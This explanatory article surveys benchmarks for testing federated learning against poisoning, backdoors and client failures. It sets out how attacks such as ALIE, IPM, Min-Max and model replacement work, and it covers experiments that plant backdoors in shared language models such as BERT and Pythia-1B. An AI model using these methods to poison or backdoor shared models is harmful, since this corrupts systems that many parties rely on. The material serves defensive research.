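# Benchmarks for the Robustness of Federated Learning to Attacks and Failures

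## What is federated learning, and how can it be attacked or fail?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate parties hold, without gathering the data in one place. Each party, called a "client", trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They were thinking of phones, because people's photos and typed messages are good training data but are often too private to upload. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) mentions later uses in next-word prediction on Google's Android keyboard, credit-risk prediction at WeBank, and drug discovery by a group of more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

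In federated learning, the server builds its model from contributions it cannot check, sent by machines it does not control. Some of those machines will be faulty, and a few may be hostile. Robustness, in this field, means how well the trained model performs despite them.

### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, breaks each round into five steps. First, the server picks some clients; phones, for instance, may qualify only while they are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The chosen clients then download the current model. Each client trains the model on its local data and returns an update, which is the difference between the trained model and the one it downloaded. The server combines the updates into one. Finally, it applies the combined update to the shared model.

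The formula for combining the updates is the aggregation rule. The usual one is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues introduced:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n_{S_t}}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $w_t$ is the list of the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ is the set of chosen clients, $\Delta_k$ is the update from client $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples on that client, and $n_{S_t}$ is the total over all chosen clients. A client with twice the data counts twice. (The original paper averages the clients' whole models instead of their updates. The weights add up to one, so the result is the same.)

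McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition models on separate small samples and averaged their parameters. The averaged model did better on the full training set than either original if both had started from the same random parameters, but it was bad if they had started from different ones. FedAvg sends every client the same starting model in each round, so the models it averages always share their starting parameters. It also lets a client make several passes over its data before sending back an update, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 in their experiments, compared with sending back a single gradient step each time.

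### Two settings, and why the server cannot look

Federated learning comes in two main forms, and an attacker's position differs a great deal between them.

In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices. In their survey, Avent and colleagues describe a typical population of a million to ten billion devices, from which the server picks 50 to 5,000 per round for 500 to 10,000 rounds. They expect 5% or more of the devices in a round to fail or drop out. Any one device will probably take part only once, so the server has no track record to judge it by.

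In the cross-silo setting, the clients are organisations, such as hospitals or banks. There are typically between two and a hundred of them, though *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives the number as dozens or hundreds. They are nearly always online, and usually all of them take part in every round. An attacker who controls one of five hospitals therefore supplies a fifth of the updates in every round, whereas an attacker who controls one phone among a hundred million may never be selected.

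In both settings, the raw data stay with the client, which is the reason for using the method, whether the motive is privacy, commercial confidentiality or law. The server therefore cannot check the data for wrong labels. It also cannot recompute an update to see whether the client really trained on anything, a difficulty that Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) point out for distributed training in general in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. The server cannot directly see software bugs either, such as one that inverts the pixel values of a client's images.

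Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, because a single update can leak information about the data behind it. The server then cannot compare one client's update with another's. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* that attackers have plenty of opportunity for poisoning because nobody else can see a client's data or training.

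### Attacks

*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) divides the threats into those that impair the model's performance and those that steal information. Information theft is a large, separate subject that belongs to privacy research. Attacks that damage the model are called poisoning, and they differ in how the corruption enters and what it is meant to achieve.

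In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with a client's training data and then lets the client train as usual. The simplest version is label flipping, such as giving pictures of a handwritten 1 the label 7. In model poisoning, the attacker skips the training and writes the update directly. Any data poisoning attack can be recast as model poisoning, since the attacker could compute and send the update that the bad data would produce. Whether the reverse holds is less clear. Avent and colleagues conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but knew of no formal statement either way. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments consistent with that conjecture, in which data poisoning had limited success against servers with a robust aggregation rule, while crafted updates did serious damage. However, corrupting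 data may be far easier than taking over a client's software, so a data poisoner could compromise many more clients.

An untargeted attack lowers the model's overall accuracy and can make it useless. A backdoor attack lowers accuracy only on inputs that the attacker chooses. The survey by Avent and colleagues describes an attacker who adds a small visual mark to training images of green cars and labels them "bird". The trained model classifies ordinary images well but labels any green car with the mark as a bird. Some backdoors need no mark, and the model learns to label all green cars as birds. Because most updates in a round come from honest clients, averaging dilutes the poisoned update, so the attacker may multiply it by a large factor before sending it.

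A server with test data can detect an untargeted attack from a drop in overall accuracy, but this check does not reveal a backdoor. For the same reason, defences against one kind of attack often fail against the other.

Researchers don't use the terms "targeted" and "untargeted" consistently. Liang and colleagues list label flipping as a targeted attack, while Fang and colleagues use it as an untargeted one. Raj and colleagues классify it as targeted if the attacker swaps particular labels and untargeted if the attacker shuffles them at random. The term "label flipping" alone therefore doesn't identify which attack a paper tested.

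### Failures without an attacker

Most failures in federated learning don't involve an attacker. Some devices lose their connection or run out of battery in the middle of a round. Others, called stragglers, finish after the server has moved on. Plain FedAvg handles both problems fairly easily, since it can average whichever updates arrive, and the server can select more clients than it needs. Dropouts are harder to handle with secure aggregation, because clients may disconnect partway through the cryptographic protocol.

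Contributions can also be corrupted by accident. The network may distort an update in transit, a bug may garble the data before training starts, a cheap camera may supply poor images, or a user may mislabel an example by accidentally tapping "not relevant". Avent and colleagues treat such noise as a mild form of poisoning. They expect it to do less damage than an attack but think it may be more common.

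"Byzantine", an older term from distributed computing, covers both attacks and failures. A Byzantine client is one that may send anything to the server. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) applies the term to crashes, faulty hardware, stalled computation and unreliable channels as well as to coordinated attacks. The definition ignores motive, which makes sense because the server sees only what clients send. A hacked phone and a phone with a failing memory chip both send a list of numbers that did not come from honest training, and an aggregation rule that can withstand any list of numbers can handle either case.

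Preparing for the worst case is demanding, however, and a server that faced only accidents might need a much less demanding defense. The term also leaves some details open, such as how to handle a missing update. Blanchard and colleagues have the server treat it as zero, while FedAvg leaves it out. If four clients send 1.0 on average and a fifth sends nothing, the server's average is 0.8 under the first convention and 1.0 under the second.

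### Four families of defence

Suppose five clients hold equal amounts of data and train a model with a single parameter. Their updates are 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and −16. FedAvg averages them to −2.4, which moves the parameter in the opposite direction from the four honest updates, and further than any of them would have moved it.

Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single Byzantine client can force any weighted sum of the updates to equal any value it likes, provided its own weight isn't zero. In this example, the honest updates add up to 4.0. An attacker who knows this and wants the average across the five clients to be −2.4 sends 5 × (−2.4) − 4.0 = −16. Defences therefore have to use something other than plain averaging.

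**Median and trimmed mean.** These rules treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values the clients sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the values, drops a fixed share $\beta$ at each end and averages the rest. In the example, dropping one value from each end removes −16 and 1.1 and leaves 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average about 0.97.

Both rules assume that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine, and the trimmed mean also needs $\beta$ to be at least the Byzantine share, which the server has to guess. Yin and colleagues assume in addition that all honest clients draw their data independently from one and the same distribution. On those terms, with $m$ clients that hold $n$ examples each and a Byzantine share $\alpha$, the error of the trimmed mean shrinks in proportion to

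$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nm}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, and for strongly convex losses (roughly, bowl-shaped ones with a single lowest point) no method can do better. The second term is ordinary sampling error, and it falls as more clients join. The first is the toll that the Byzantine clients take. Recruiting more clients does not reduce it if the Byzantine share stays the same.

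The trimmed mean limits the attacker's influence but does not eliminate it. Whatever the fifth client sends in the example, the trimmed mean stays between 0.97 and 1.03. That shift is tiny for one parameter in one round, but a real model has millions of parameters and trains for hundreds of rounds, and the attacks by Fang and colleagues rely on such shifts accumulating.

**Krum.** Blanchard and colleagues proposed choosing one whole update, the one with the closest neighbours. With $n$ clients of which at most $f$ are Byzantine, each update receives the score

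$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \Gamma_i} \lVert \Delta_j - \Delta_i \rVert^2$$

where $\Gamma_i$ is the set of the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to update $i$. The lowest score wins. It might seem simpler to sum the distances to all the other updates, but colluding attackers can beat that version: some of them send extreme values that drag the centre of the group far away, and one accomplice sends an update that sits exactly at the new centre. Counting only near neighbours shuts the extreme values out. In the example $n$ is 5 and $f$ is 1, so each update has two neighbours that count, and Krum picks 1.0.

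The proof requires that $2f + 2 < n$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are attackers, that honest updates all estimate the same gradient, and that the spread among them is small compared with the gradient itself. Dropouts alone can break the first condition. Ten clients with two attackers satisfy it, but if four honest clients lose their connection, it fails because $n$ falls to 6 and $2f + 2$ is also 6.

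Krum also throws away every update except one. In practice, people often prefer MultiKrum, an extension that uses several of the best-placed updates, although for years its robustness was less well understood. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave what they describe as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, with bounds never worse than Krum's. Such proofs don't establish how well a rule works in practice. When Fang and colleagues designed updates specifically to mislead Krum, the error rate of a classifier for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, rose from 0.11 to 0.75.

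**Norm clipping.** Here the server keeps the average but caps the length of each update at a limit $\tau$:

$$\Delta_i \leftarrow \Delta_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)$$

With $\tau$ at 1.5, the −16 becomes −1.5 and the average is 0.5, which is in the right direction again but half the proper size. The rule relies on harmful updates being large and on the server finding a limit that most honest updates stay under. It does nothing to stop a patient attacker who stays under the limit. Systems often add random noise to the clipped average, which turns the procedure into a form of differential privacy (a guarantee that no single participant can change the result much). Avent and colleagues report that backdoors built on rare, untypical inputs get past this defence too. They also note that nobody had worked out how to set the limit and the noise for a given model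 and share of attackers.

Clipping can be used with secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server, whereas the median, Krum and the trimmed mean require access to those updates. Each client can clip its own update and attach a cryptographic proof that it did so, though efficient proofs of this kind were still a research topic when the survey appeared.

**Comparison with a server reference.** The defences above look for agreement among the clients. FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, gives the server a small clean dataset of its own, from which it computes its own update $\Delta_0$ each round. Every client then receives a trust score, the cosine of the angle between its update and the server's, with negative values set to zero:

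$$TS_i = \max\bigl(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\bigr)$$

The server rescales each update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and averages the results, weighted by trust. With a single parameter, the cosine can only be 1 or −1. If the server's own update is 1.0, the four honest clients score 1, the fifth scores 0, and the weighted average is 1.0.

FLTrust does not need an honest majority. In its developers' own tests on a version of MNIST, its error rate was 0.04 with 60% of the clients malicious, the same as FedAvg's without any attack, even when they had optimised the attack against FLTrust. The server's dataset can contain fewer than a hundred examples, but it must be clean and must not differ too much from the clients' combined data. This is a fairly strong requirement, because people choose federated learning when the server cannot have the clients' data.

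### When the outlier is honest

The same five numbers could also arise without an attack, for example if the fifth client were a children's hospital and the other four treated adults. If the model is meant to serve all five equally, the correct combined update would then be the plain average, −2.4.

| Rule | Result | Error if −16 is an attack (honest average 1.0) | Error if −16 is honest (average −2.4) |
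|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | −2.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | 0.03 | 3.37 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Clipping at 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| FLTrust, reference 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.4 |

The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so no rule in the table can distinguish them. A real hospital would rarely be such an extreme outlier, so the figures exaggerate the loss. But the effect is real, and in the cross-silo setting it hits the same client in every round, so the finished model may have learned almost nothing from the children's hospital. Avent and colleagues warn of the same problem on phones, where a long tail of unusual users may be mistaken for noise.

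Data that differ between clients are called heterogeneous, or non-IID, and they are normal in federated learning. McMahan and colleagues listed non-IID data first among the defining properties of federated learning, but the proofs for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum all assume that the data are IID. Blanchard and colleagues count a biased distribution of the data among the possible causes of a Byzantine failure, so the children's hospital would count as faulty. FLTrust could in principle do better if the server's dataset included a few children's records.

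### What a benchmark fixes

Whether trimming is a good idea therefore depends on conditions outside the formula, which a benchmark has to specify. It sets the task, meaning the dataset and the model to train, and how the data are split among the clients, since the split affects whether an honest client can look like an attacker. It also sets a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, for instance, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) mostly assume an attacker who wants to lower overall accuracy, knows the aggregation rule and every client's updates, and controls 20% of the clients. For failures without an attacker, the benchmark instead specifies how many clients drop out or send garbage, and when. Finally, it sets the score. Losing one small hospital would barely change average accuracy but would largely determine a score based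 on the worst-served client.

The word "benchmark" is often used for three different things. A framework is software for running federated learning, real or simulated. A suite is a framework with built-in attacks and defences, which researchers can use to assemble their own experiments. A benchmark in the strict sense fixes the tasks, rules and scoring so that independent groups can produce comparable results. Two papers that use the same suite can still be impossible to compare if one simulates ten clients with similar data and the other a thousand with very different data.

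A benchmark becomes standard when independent groups use the same version of it and reviewers expect to see results from it. No technical feature guarantees this. In 2019, Avent and colleagues called for standard metrics and benchmark datasets for each of the two settings. Seven years later, Raj and colleagues found that researchers still used different datasets, data splits, attacks and metrics, which made it hard to compare methods.

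## Which attacks do existing benchmarks and frameworks include?

At least eight suites have built-in attacks, and many other general-purpose frameworks can run federated learning but don't include attacks. A lack of software therefore isn't why results are so hard to compare. Together, the suites contain more than twenty different attacks. In most of these attacks, clients either send bad updates to ruin the model or plant a backdoor in it.

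### General frameworks

Most general frameworks don't include attacks. LEAF, a 2018 benchmark, is useful mainly for its datasets, which divide naturally between clients. FEMNIST, for example, splits handwritten characters by writer. FedScale simulates large-scale training and is more useful for testing device failures. FATE is software that companies can deploy. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) reports that LEAF, FedML, Flower, TensorFlow Federated and PySyft have no built-in way to simulate Byzantine clients or to compare robust aggregation rules systematically.

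*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 14 platforms and listed a defence against poisoning for only three.

| Platform | Developer | Secure aggregation | Defence against poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow Federated | Google | – | – |
| FLUTE | Microsoft | – | – |
| FATE | WeBank | Yes | – |
| IBM FL | IBM | Yes | Krum |
| MindSpore FL | Huawei | Yes | – |
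| PySyft | OpenMined | – | – |
| FedLearner | ByteDance | – | – |
| FederatedScope | Alibaba | – | Krum, Bulyan and others |
| PaddleFL | Baidu | Yes | – |
| FedScale | University of Michigan | Yes | – |
| FedML | University of Southern California | Yes | – |
| FedLab | University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | – | – |
| PFLlib | Shanghai Jiao Tong University | – | – |
| Flower | University of Cambridge | Yes | Krum, Bulyan |

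(Bulyan uses Krum to shortlist updates, then averages the values closest to the median for each parameter.)

All 14 platforms support FedAvg and at least one privacy technique, so their developers evidently put more work into preventing leaks than into preventing poisoning. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of poisoning defences and the extra computation and infrastructure they need. The two goals also conflict. IBM FL and Flower offer both secure aggregation and Krum, but a user can't simply turn on both, because Krum needs access to the individual updates that secure aggregation hides.

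At least one entry in the table is wrong. *FedSecurity* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2023) describes a security component of FedML with more than a dozen defences, including Krum, Bulyan and the trimmed mean. The component, whose code is in FedML's public repository, also simulates Byzantine clients, so González and colleagues are wrong about FedML too.

The entry for FederatedScope is in dispute. Chen and colleagues say it includes the defences Krum and Bulyan, but Han and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it had no defences. Alibaba may have added them between the two papers, or one of the papers may be mistaken. Flower's entry is correct but incomplete. Flower's documentation page *FLANDERS* describes a further defence, a filter that treats the clients' successive models as a time series and looks for anomalies. The *API Reference* for FedEval, a framework that isn't among the 14, lists modules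 for the defences Krum, Bulyan, the median, trimming and norm clipping.

So the count of eleven undefended platforms is too high by at least one, though the general picture probably holds. Including a defence is also different from including a way to test it. Flower's implementation of Krum helps a company that has already decided to use Krum, but a researcher who wants to know whether Krum works still needs an attack to run against it.

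### Suites for untargeted attacks

AggregaThor (2019) is the oldest of the eight suites. *Blades* (Li, Ngai and colleagues, 2022) reports that AggregaThor supports only FedSGD, the older style of distributed training in which each client sends a single gradient per round, and gives users limited ability to add their own attacks and defences.

Li and colleagues built Blades to fill that gap. It includes six attacks, all untargeted. In the three crude ones, malicious clients flip their training labels, reverse the sign of their gradients, or send random noise. The other three are designed to make malicious clients look more like honest ones, and most later suites also include them.

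The best known of these is A Little Is Enough, or ALIE. For each parameter, the attackers work out the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the honest updates, and they all send $\mu - z\sigma$. They want $z$ to be as large as possible without making themselves outliers. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, the paper behind a later suite called FLPoison, give the limit as

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{n - \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor}{n - f}$$

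where $n$ is the number of clients, $f$ is the number of malicious ones, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious. A majority is 26, so the attackers need 16 honest clients whose values lie even further out than theirs. That is 40% of the 40 honest clients, which puts $z$ at about 0.25. With 24 malicious clients, they need only two honest ones, and $z$ rises to about 1.4. A quarter of a standard deviation isn't much, but the attackers apply it to every parameter in every round.

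Inner product manipulation, or IPM, sends the average honest update multiplied by $-\varepsilon$. With 10 malicious clients out of 50, plain averaging then gives

$$\frac{40 - 10\varepsilon}{50}\,\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the honest average. The model moves backwards if $\varepsilon$ is above 4. A small $\varepsilon$ such as 0.1 barely affects the plain average, but it can fool a robust rule. If honest updates vary a lot, the malicious ones sit comfortably among them, and a rule that picks one of them takes a small step in the wrong direction. (The formula that Zhang and colleagues print for FLPoison multiplies the sum of the honest updates by $-\varepsilon$, and not their average. If the code does the same, an attack with the same $\varepsilon$ is 40 times as strong there as in Blades.)

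The last of the six, Min-Max, moves the malicious update away from the honest average until its distance to the furthest honest update equals the largest distance between any two honest updates.

Li and colleagues ran these attacks against six aggregation rules on three datasets, in about 1,500 trials. The rules include the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Three newer rules filter out suspicious updates before aggregating the rest. One of these, SignGuard, groups updates by how many of their entries are positive or negative and keeps the largest group. Blades supports both FedSGD and FedAvg. Its online documentation also describes two ways to make clients' data differ. Blades can distribute shards of the dataset among clients, or it can use a Dirichlet split, which draws each client's mix of labels at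 random, with lower values of the parameter $\alpha$ making the clients less alike.

All clients take part in every round of these experiments. Li and colleagues chose this because most defences assume that fewer than half of the updates are malicious, and random selection can break that assumption. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random. On average two of the ten will be malicious, but in about one round in forty there will be five or more. Over 2,000 rounds, the defence would have no guarantee in about fifty. Leaving such rounds out is reasonable when testing a defence under the conditions it assumes, but a company that trains on phones can't leave them out.

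ByzFL, the suite that González and colleagues released in 2025, also covers untargeted attacks. It has ten aggregation rules and four methods for preprocessing updates before aggregation. One of these methods, nearest-neighbour mixing, blends each update with the ones closest to it, so that an honest client with unusual data looks less like an attacker. Users can train with FedAvg or distributed gradient descent, on IID data or one of several non-IID splits.

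ByzFL's attacks include sign flipping, label flipping, IPM and ALIE. C4DT's *ByzFL*, the current project summary from EPFL's digital-trust centre, also lists Mimic, in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. The copies look normal because an honest client computed the original, but they cause that update to be counted several times.

ByzFL also has stronger versions of two attacks, Opt-ALIE and Opt-IPM. The ordinary versions use a fixed strength $\tau$ (the $z$ or $\varepsilon$ above). The stronger ones try a range of values and keep the one that does most damage to the aggregation rule in use:

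$$\tau_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{\tau} \bigl\lVert A(\tau) - \bar{\Delta} \bigr\rVert_2$$

Here $A(\tau)$ is the rule's output when the malicious clients attack with strength $\tau$. These attacks are adaptive because they change with the defence, but they adapt only their strength and always keep the direction used by ALIE or IPM. ByzFL then scores each rule by its accuracy under the worst of the attacks the user has chosen.

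### Suites for backdoors

*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes Backdoors101 as a popular framework for developing new backdoor attacks and defences. It criticises existing frameworks, including Backdoors101 and FLPoison, for training simulated clients one after another, making new methods awkward to add, and mostly using image data split artificially among clients.

Their own suite, BackFed, trains clients in parallel. With 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it ran more than seven times as fast as FLPoison. It has 14 backdoor attacks. Half of them work through the training data and differ mainly in the trigger:

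- A fixed-pattern attack stamps the same small mark on every poisoned image.
- A distributed attack, known as DBA, splits the mark into pieces and gives each malicious client one piece.
- An edge-case attack needs no mark. It uses rare but genuine inputs, such as digits in an unusual handwriting.
- A3FL and IBA compute a trigger that suits the current model, which makes the backdoor easier to learn.

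The other seven attacks change the training or the update itself. Model replacement scales up the malicious update. Neurotoxin changes only parameters that honest clients rarely update, so that their later training takes longer to erase the backdoor.

BackFed's tasks are closer to the cross-device setting than those of most other suites. In three of them, each client holds the data of one real writer or user. FEMNIST has 3,550 clients, and the server picks 30 per round. Next-word prediction on Reddit comments has 83,293 clients, with 100 picked per round, and sentiment analysis has 660,120, with 50 picked per round. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have 100 clients each and use a Dirichlet split.

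In BackFed, the attacker controls 10% of the clients. These clients can share triggers and updates with each other, but the attacker doesn't know the honest updates or the aggregation rule. Dao and colleagues assume the server has no clean data of its own, so they can't test FLTrust, which needs such data and is one of the strongest defences in FLPoison's experiments. BackFed still includes 17 defences. Nine are aggregation rules, and six are designed to detect and discard malicious updates.

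In *BackFed*, the attack begins after the model has converged and lasts for 300 rounds. Training then continues for another 300 rounds to see how long the backdoor survives. Users can also have all the malicious clients attack in a single round, or set a time limit for local training. The ICLR 2026 version of *BackFed* reports that most backdoor attacks need so much computation that a server could stop them with a time limit.

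### Suites that combine the two

FedSecurity, the FedML component that Han and colleagues describe, includes untargeted attacks and backdoors. Its Byzantine clients can send zeros, random numbers or a reversed update. Its backdoors include model replacement and edge-case attacks. It also includes "lazy workers" (clients that skip training and send a made-up update) and three attacks that reconstruct clients' private data from what they send.

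The FedSecurity paper tests much less than the software contains. Most of the experiments use ten clients, one of them malicious, and FedAvg on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet split. Han and colleagues justify the small number of clients by saying that federated learning between businesses usually involves fewer than ten parties. They tried only three defences: MultiKrum, the geometric median, and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. They also ran one test on real hardware, using 70 devices from Theta Network, a network of volunteers' computers, with seven malicious clients and a simple digit-recognition model.

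FedSecurity runs its attack code on the simulated server, where the code can read the models of all the clients in the round. This is convenient for the programmer but makes it easy to write an attack that no real client could carry out.

FLPoison is the most systematic of the combined suites. Zhang and colleagues ran each of 15 attacks against each of 17 defences, on two datasets, with two training algorithms, and on both IID and non-IID data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Eight of the attacks are untargeted, including ALIE, IPM, Min-Max and Mimic. The rest are backdoors and a targeted form of label flipping.

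Their results show why defences need to be tested against both targeted and untargeted attacks. FLTrust ranked among the two best defences against untargeted attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the average success rate of the targeted attacks only from 57.9% to 46.3%, while MultiKrum reduced it to 8.6%.

FLPoison is narrower in other respects, since its experiments use only MNIST and CIFAR-10 and all clients take part in every round. Attackers who flip signs or send noise need to know nothing about the other clients, whereas those who use ALIE, IPM or Min-Max see the honest updates before sending their own. The software supports FedSGD, FedAvg and FedOpt, a generalisation of FedAvg that lets the server scale the combined update. Zhang and colleagues tested FedSGD and FedOpt, with the scale set to 1.

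TFLlib, a suite Chen and colleagues released in 2026, includes six backdoor attacks and, by their count, nine untargeted ones, although they name ten. Its tasks cover images, tables and text. To see how dangerous the attacks are to an ordinary deployment, Chen and colleagues ran them against plain FedAvg with no defence, which is what most platforms in their table use. The experiments have 100 clients, and the server picks ten at random each round.

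Their attackers are weaker than those in the other suites. They control between 1% and 10% of the clients, can't scale up their updates, and see one another's updates but not those of honest clients. TFLlib also gives clients different computing power and unreliable connections, so some updates never reach the server.

### Coverage compared

The table below compares the six suites that have appeared since 2022. A dash means that the suite's paper and documentation don't show support, though a user could often add it.

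| Threat | Blades | FedSecurity | FLPoison | ByzFL | BackFed | TFLlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted attack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Backdoor | – | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Adaptive attack | Listed | – | Against Krum | Yes | – | No defence to adapt to |
| Threat that changes during training | – | – | – | – | Starts and stops | – |
| Dropout | – | – | – | – | Time limits | Yes |
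| Malicious server | – | Privacy only | – | – | – | – |
| Decentralised training (no server) | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Language-model fine-tuning | – | Yes | – | – | Small models | – |

The row on adaptive attacks needs explanation because the suites use the word "adaptive" differently. Blades' documentation lists an adaptive attack called DistanceMaximization, which comes from the same paper as Min-Max. Min-Max adapts to the current round's honest updates but does not use the server's aggregation rule. The attack by Fang and colleagues does use the aggregation rule. In FLPoison's version, the attackers simulate Krum on their own machines and adjust the malicious update until Krum selects it. TFLlib also includes that attack, but its experiments have no defence for it to target.

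The row on changing threats includes only attacks designed to change their timing, method or participants. It excludes the many attacks that only recompute their updates every round, as well as changes in the number of attackers caused by random client selection, because neither tests whether a defence can cope with an opponent who behaves well for 500 rounds and then attacks.

Two suites marked "Yes" for the same attack may also contain different attacks under that name. Label flipping in Blades reverses the whole list of labels, so in a ten-class task 0 becomes 9 and 1 becomes 8. FedSecurity's version only relabels class 3 as 9 and class 2 as 1. The Blades attack lowers accuracy on all classes, while FedSecurity's affects only a few.

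Most of the suites' own papers compare their software with competing suites, which would make such a table easier to fill in, but these comparisons aren't reliable. Li and colleagues write that FedSecurity, which they call by its earlier name, FedMLSecurity, doesn't support FedSGD, but Han, Buyukates and colleagues (*FedMLSecurity*, 2023) list FedSGD among the algorithms it works with. González and colleagues write that Blades wasn't designed to be extended, but Li and colleagues name extensibility as one of its three design goals. Zhang and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, FLPoison is the first large-scale unified benchmark for poisoning defences, but the seven earlier works they compare it with don't include Blades or FedSecurity.

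### Language models

Companies and hospitals may want to fine-tune a large language model together without pooling their documents, but joint fine-tuning would expose the model to the same kinds of poisoning. Of the six suites, only FedSecurity has published tests on a language model with a billion or more parameters. Han and colleagues thought that defences might do worse on such models because they have so many parameters and are trained on messy data.

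In their first experiment, ten clients trained BERT, an older and fairly small language model, to sort newsgroup posts by topic. One client tried to plant a backdoor by model replacement. The server used MultiKrum, which kept five of the ten updates, and accuracy returned to nearly its level without an attack. But accuracy on the ordinary task doesn't show whether the model has a backdoor, so the experiment shows only that MultiKrum repaired the damage to that task.

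The second experiment used Pythia-1B, a text-generating model with about a billion parameters, and a set of biomedical questions. One of seven clients sent Byzantine updates, and MultiKrum kept two of the seven updates. The attack raised the model's error on test questions considerably, and MultiKrum undid most of the harm. This is evidence that the rule can run on a model of this size and stop a crude attack, but it is little evidence that the rule can stop attackers who try to hide.

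Some defences may be impractical for such models. Han and colleagues left out FoolsGold because it has to store updates from earlier rounds. At four bytes per parameter, one update for Pythia-1B takes about 4 gigabytes, so storing one past update for each of the seven clients takes about 28 gigabytes.

Neither experiment tests perhaps the most worrying attack, in which a client trains on harmful answers so that the shared chatbot learns to give them. This attack would also be harder to score, because somebody has to judge whether a paragraph of medical advice is harmful, whereas a classifier's answer can be checked against the attacker's label.

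Two other suites include text, but on a smaller scale. TFLlib uses transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to classify film reviews and news stories. BackFed uses a compact relative of BERT for sentiment analysis and an older type of network for next-word prediction. Dao and colleagues kept all of BackFed's models below 20 million parameters, about one-fiftieth the size of Pythia-1B, because they had phones and similar devices in mind.

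### Why the same threats are missing

Blades, ByzFL and BackFed each cover either untargeted attacks or backdoors, but not both, partly because each collects work from only one of two lines of research. Zhang and colleagues observe that most untargeted attacks, and the defences against them, assume FedSGD, while most work on backdoors uses FedOpt. Blades and ByzFL continue the first line, and BackFed continues the second.

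The software probably explains more. In ByzFL, an attack is a function that receives the current round's honest updates and returns a malicious one. FedSecurity's model-poisoning attacks have a similar form. Any attack that fits this form takes only a few lines of code to add, so suites accumulate them. But a client that drops out returns nothing, and an attacker who changes tactics halfway through needs a memory and a schedule. To simulate either, the programmer has to change the training loop. BackFed and TFLlib, the two suites with some support for such threats, also put the most work into simulating which clients take part and when.

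The suites don't test attacks by the server, for a similar reason. Nearly all the defences run on the server, so the suites have to trust it. Dao and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and González and colleagues also describe the server as trusted. A malicious server could switch the defence off, so testing that threat would require defences that run on the clients. Decentralised training, in which clients exchange updates directly, has no server to run the defence. ByzFL may be the easiest starting point for testing this setting, because its aggregation rules and attacks also work outside its training loop. A researcher could have each client apply a rule to the updates it receives from its neighbours.

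Computing time limits how well benchmarks cover the remaining two rows, adaptive attacks and language models. Zhang and colleagues measured how long each attack took on LeNet-5, a tiny network for recognising digits. The attack by Fang and colleagues took 97 times as long as normal training, because it has to run Krum repeatedly to find an update that Krum will accept. Large models need more computation for every run, whatever the attack. Testing FLPoison's 15 attacks against its 17 defences takes 255 training runs, even with a single dataset, training algorithm and data split. That is manageable with LeNet-5, but Han and colleagues tested only one attack against one defence with Pythia-1B.

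## How are failures without an attacker tested?

Most suites with built-in attacks simulate honest clients whose equipment works. Researchers study failures mostly in separate projects. FedScale simulates phones that drop out or run slowly, and the benchmarks FedNoisy and FNBench cover wrong labels. Corrupted updates have no benchmark of their own, and tests of them are scattered across papers on other subjects.

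### Clients that drop out or answer late

When a client drops out, the server averages fewer updates, so the result is noisier. If the same clients keep dropping out, the model also learns less from their data. Wang, Fan and colleagues describe these effects in *FedGS* as slower convergence and a biased final model.

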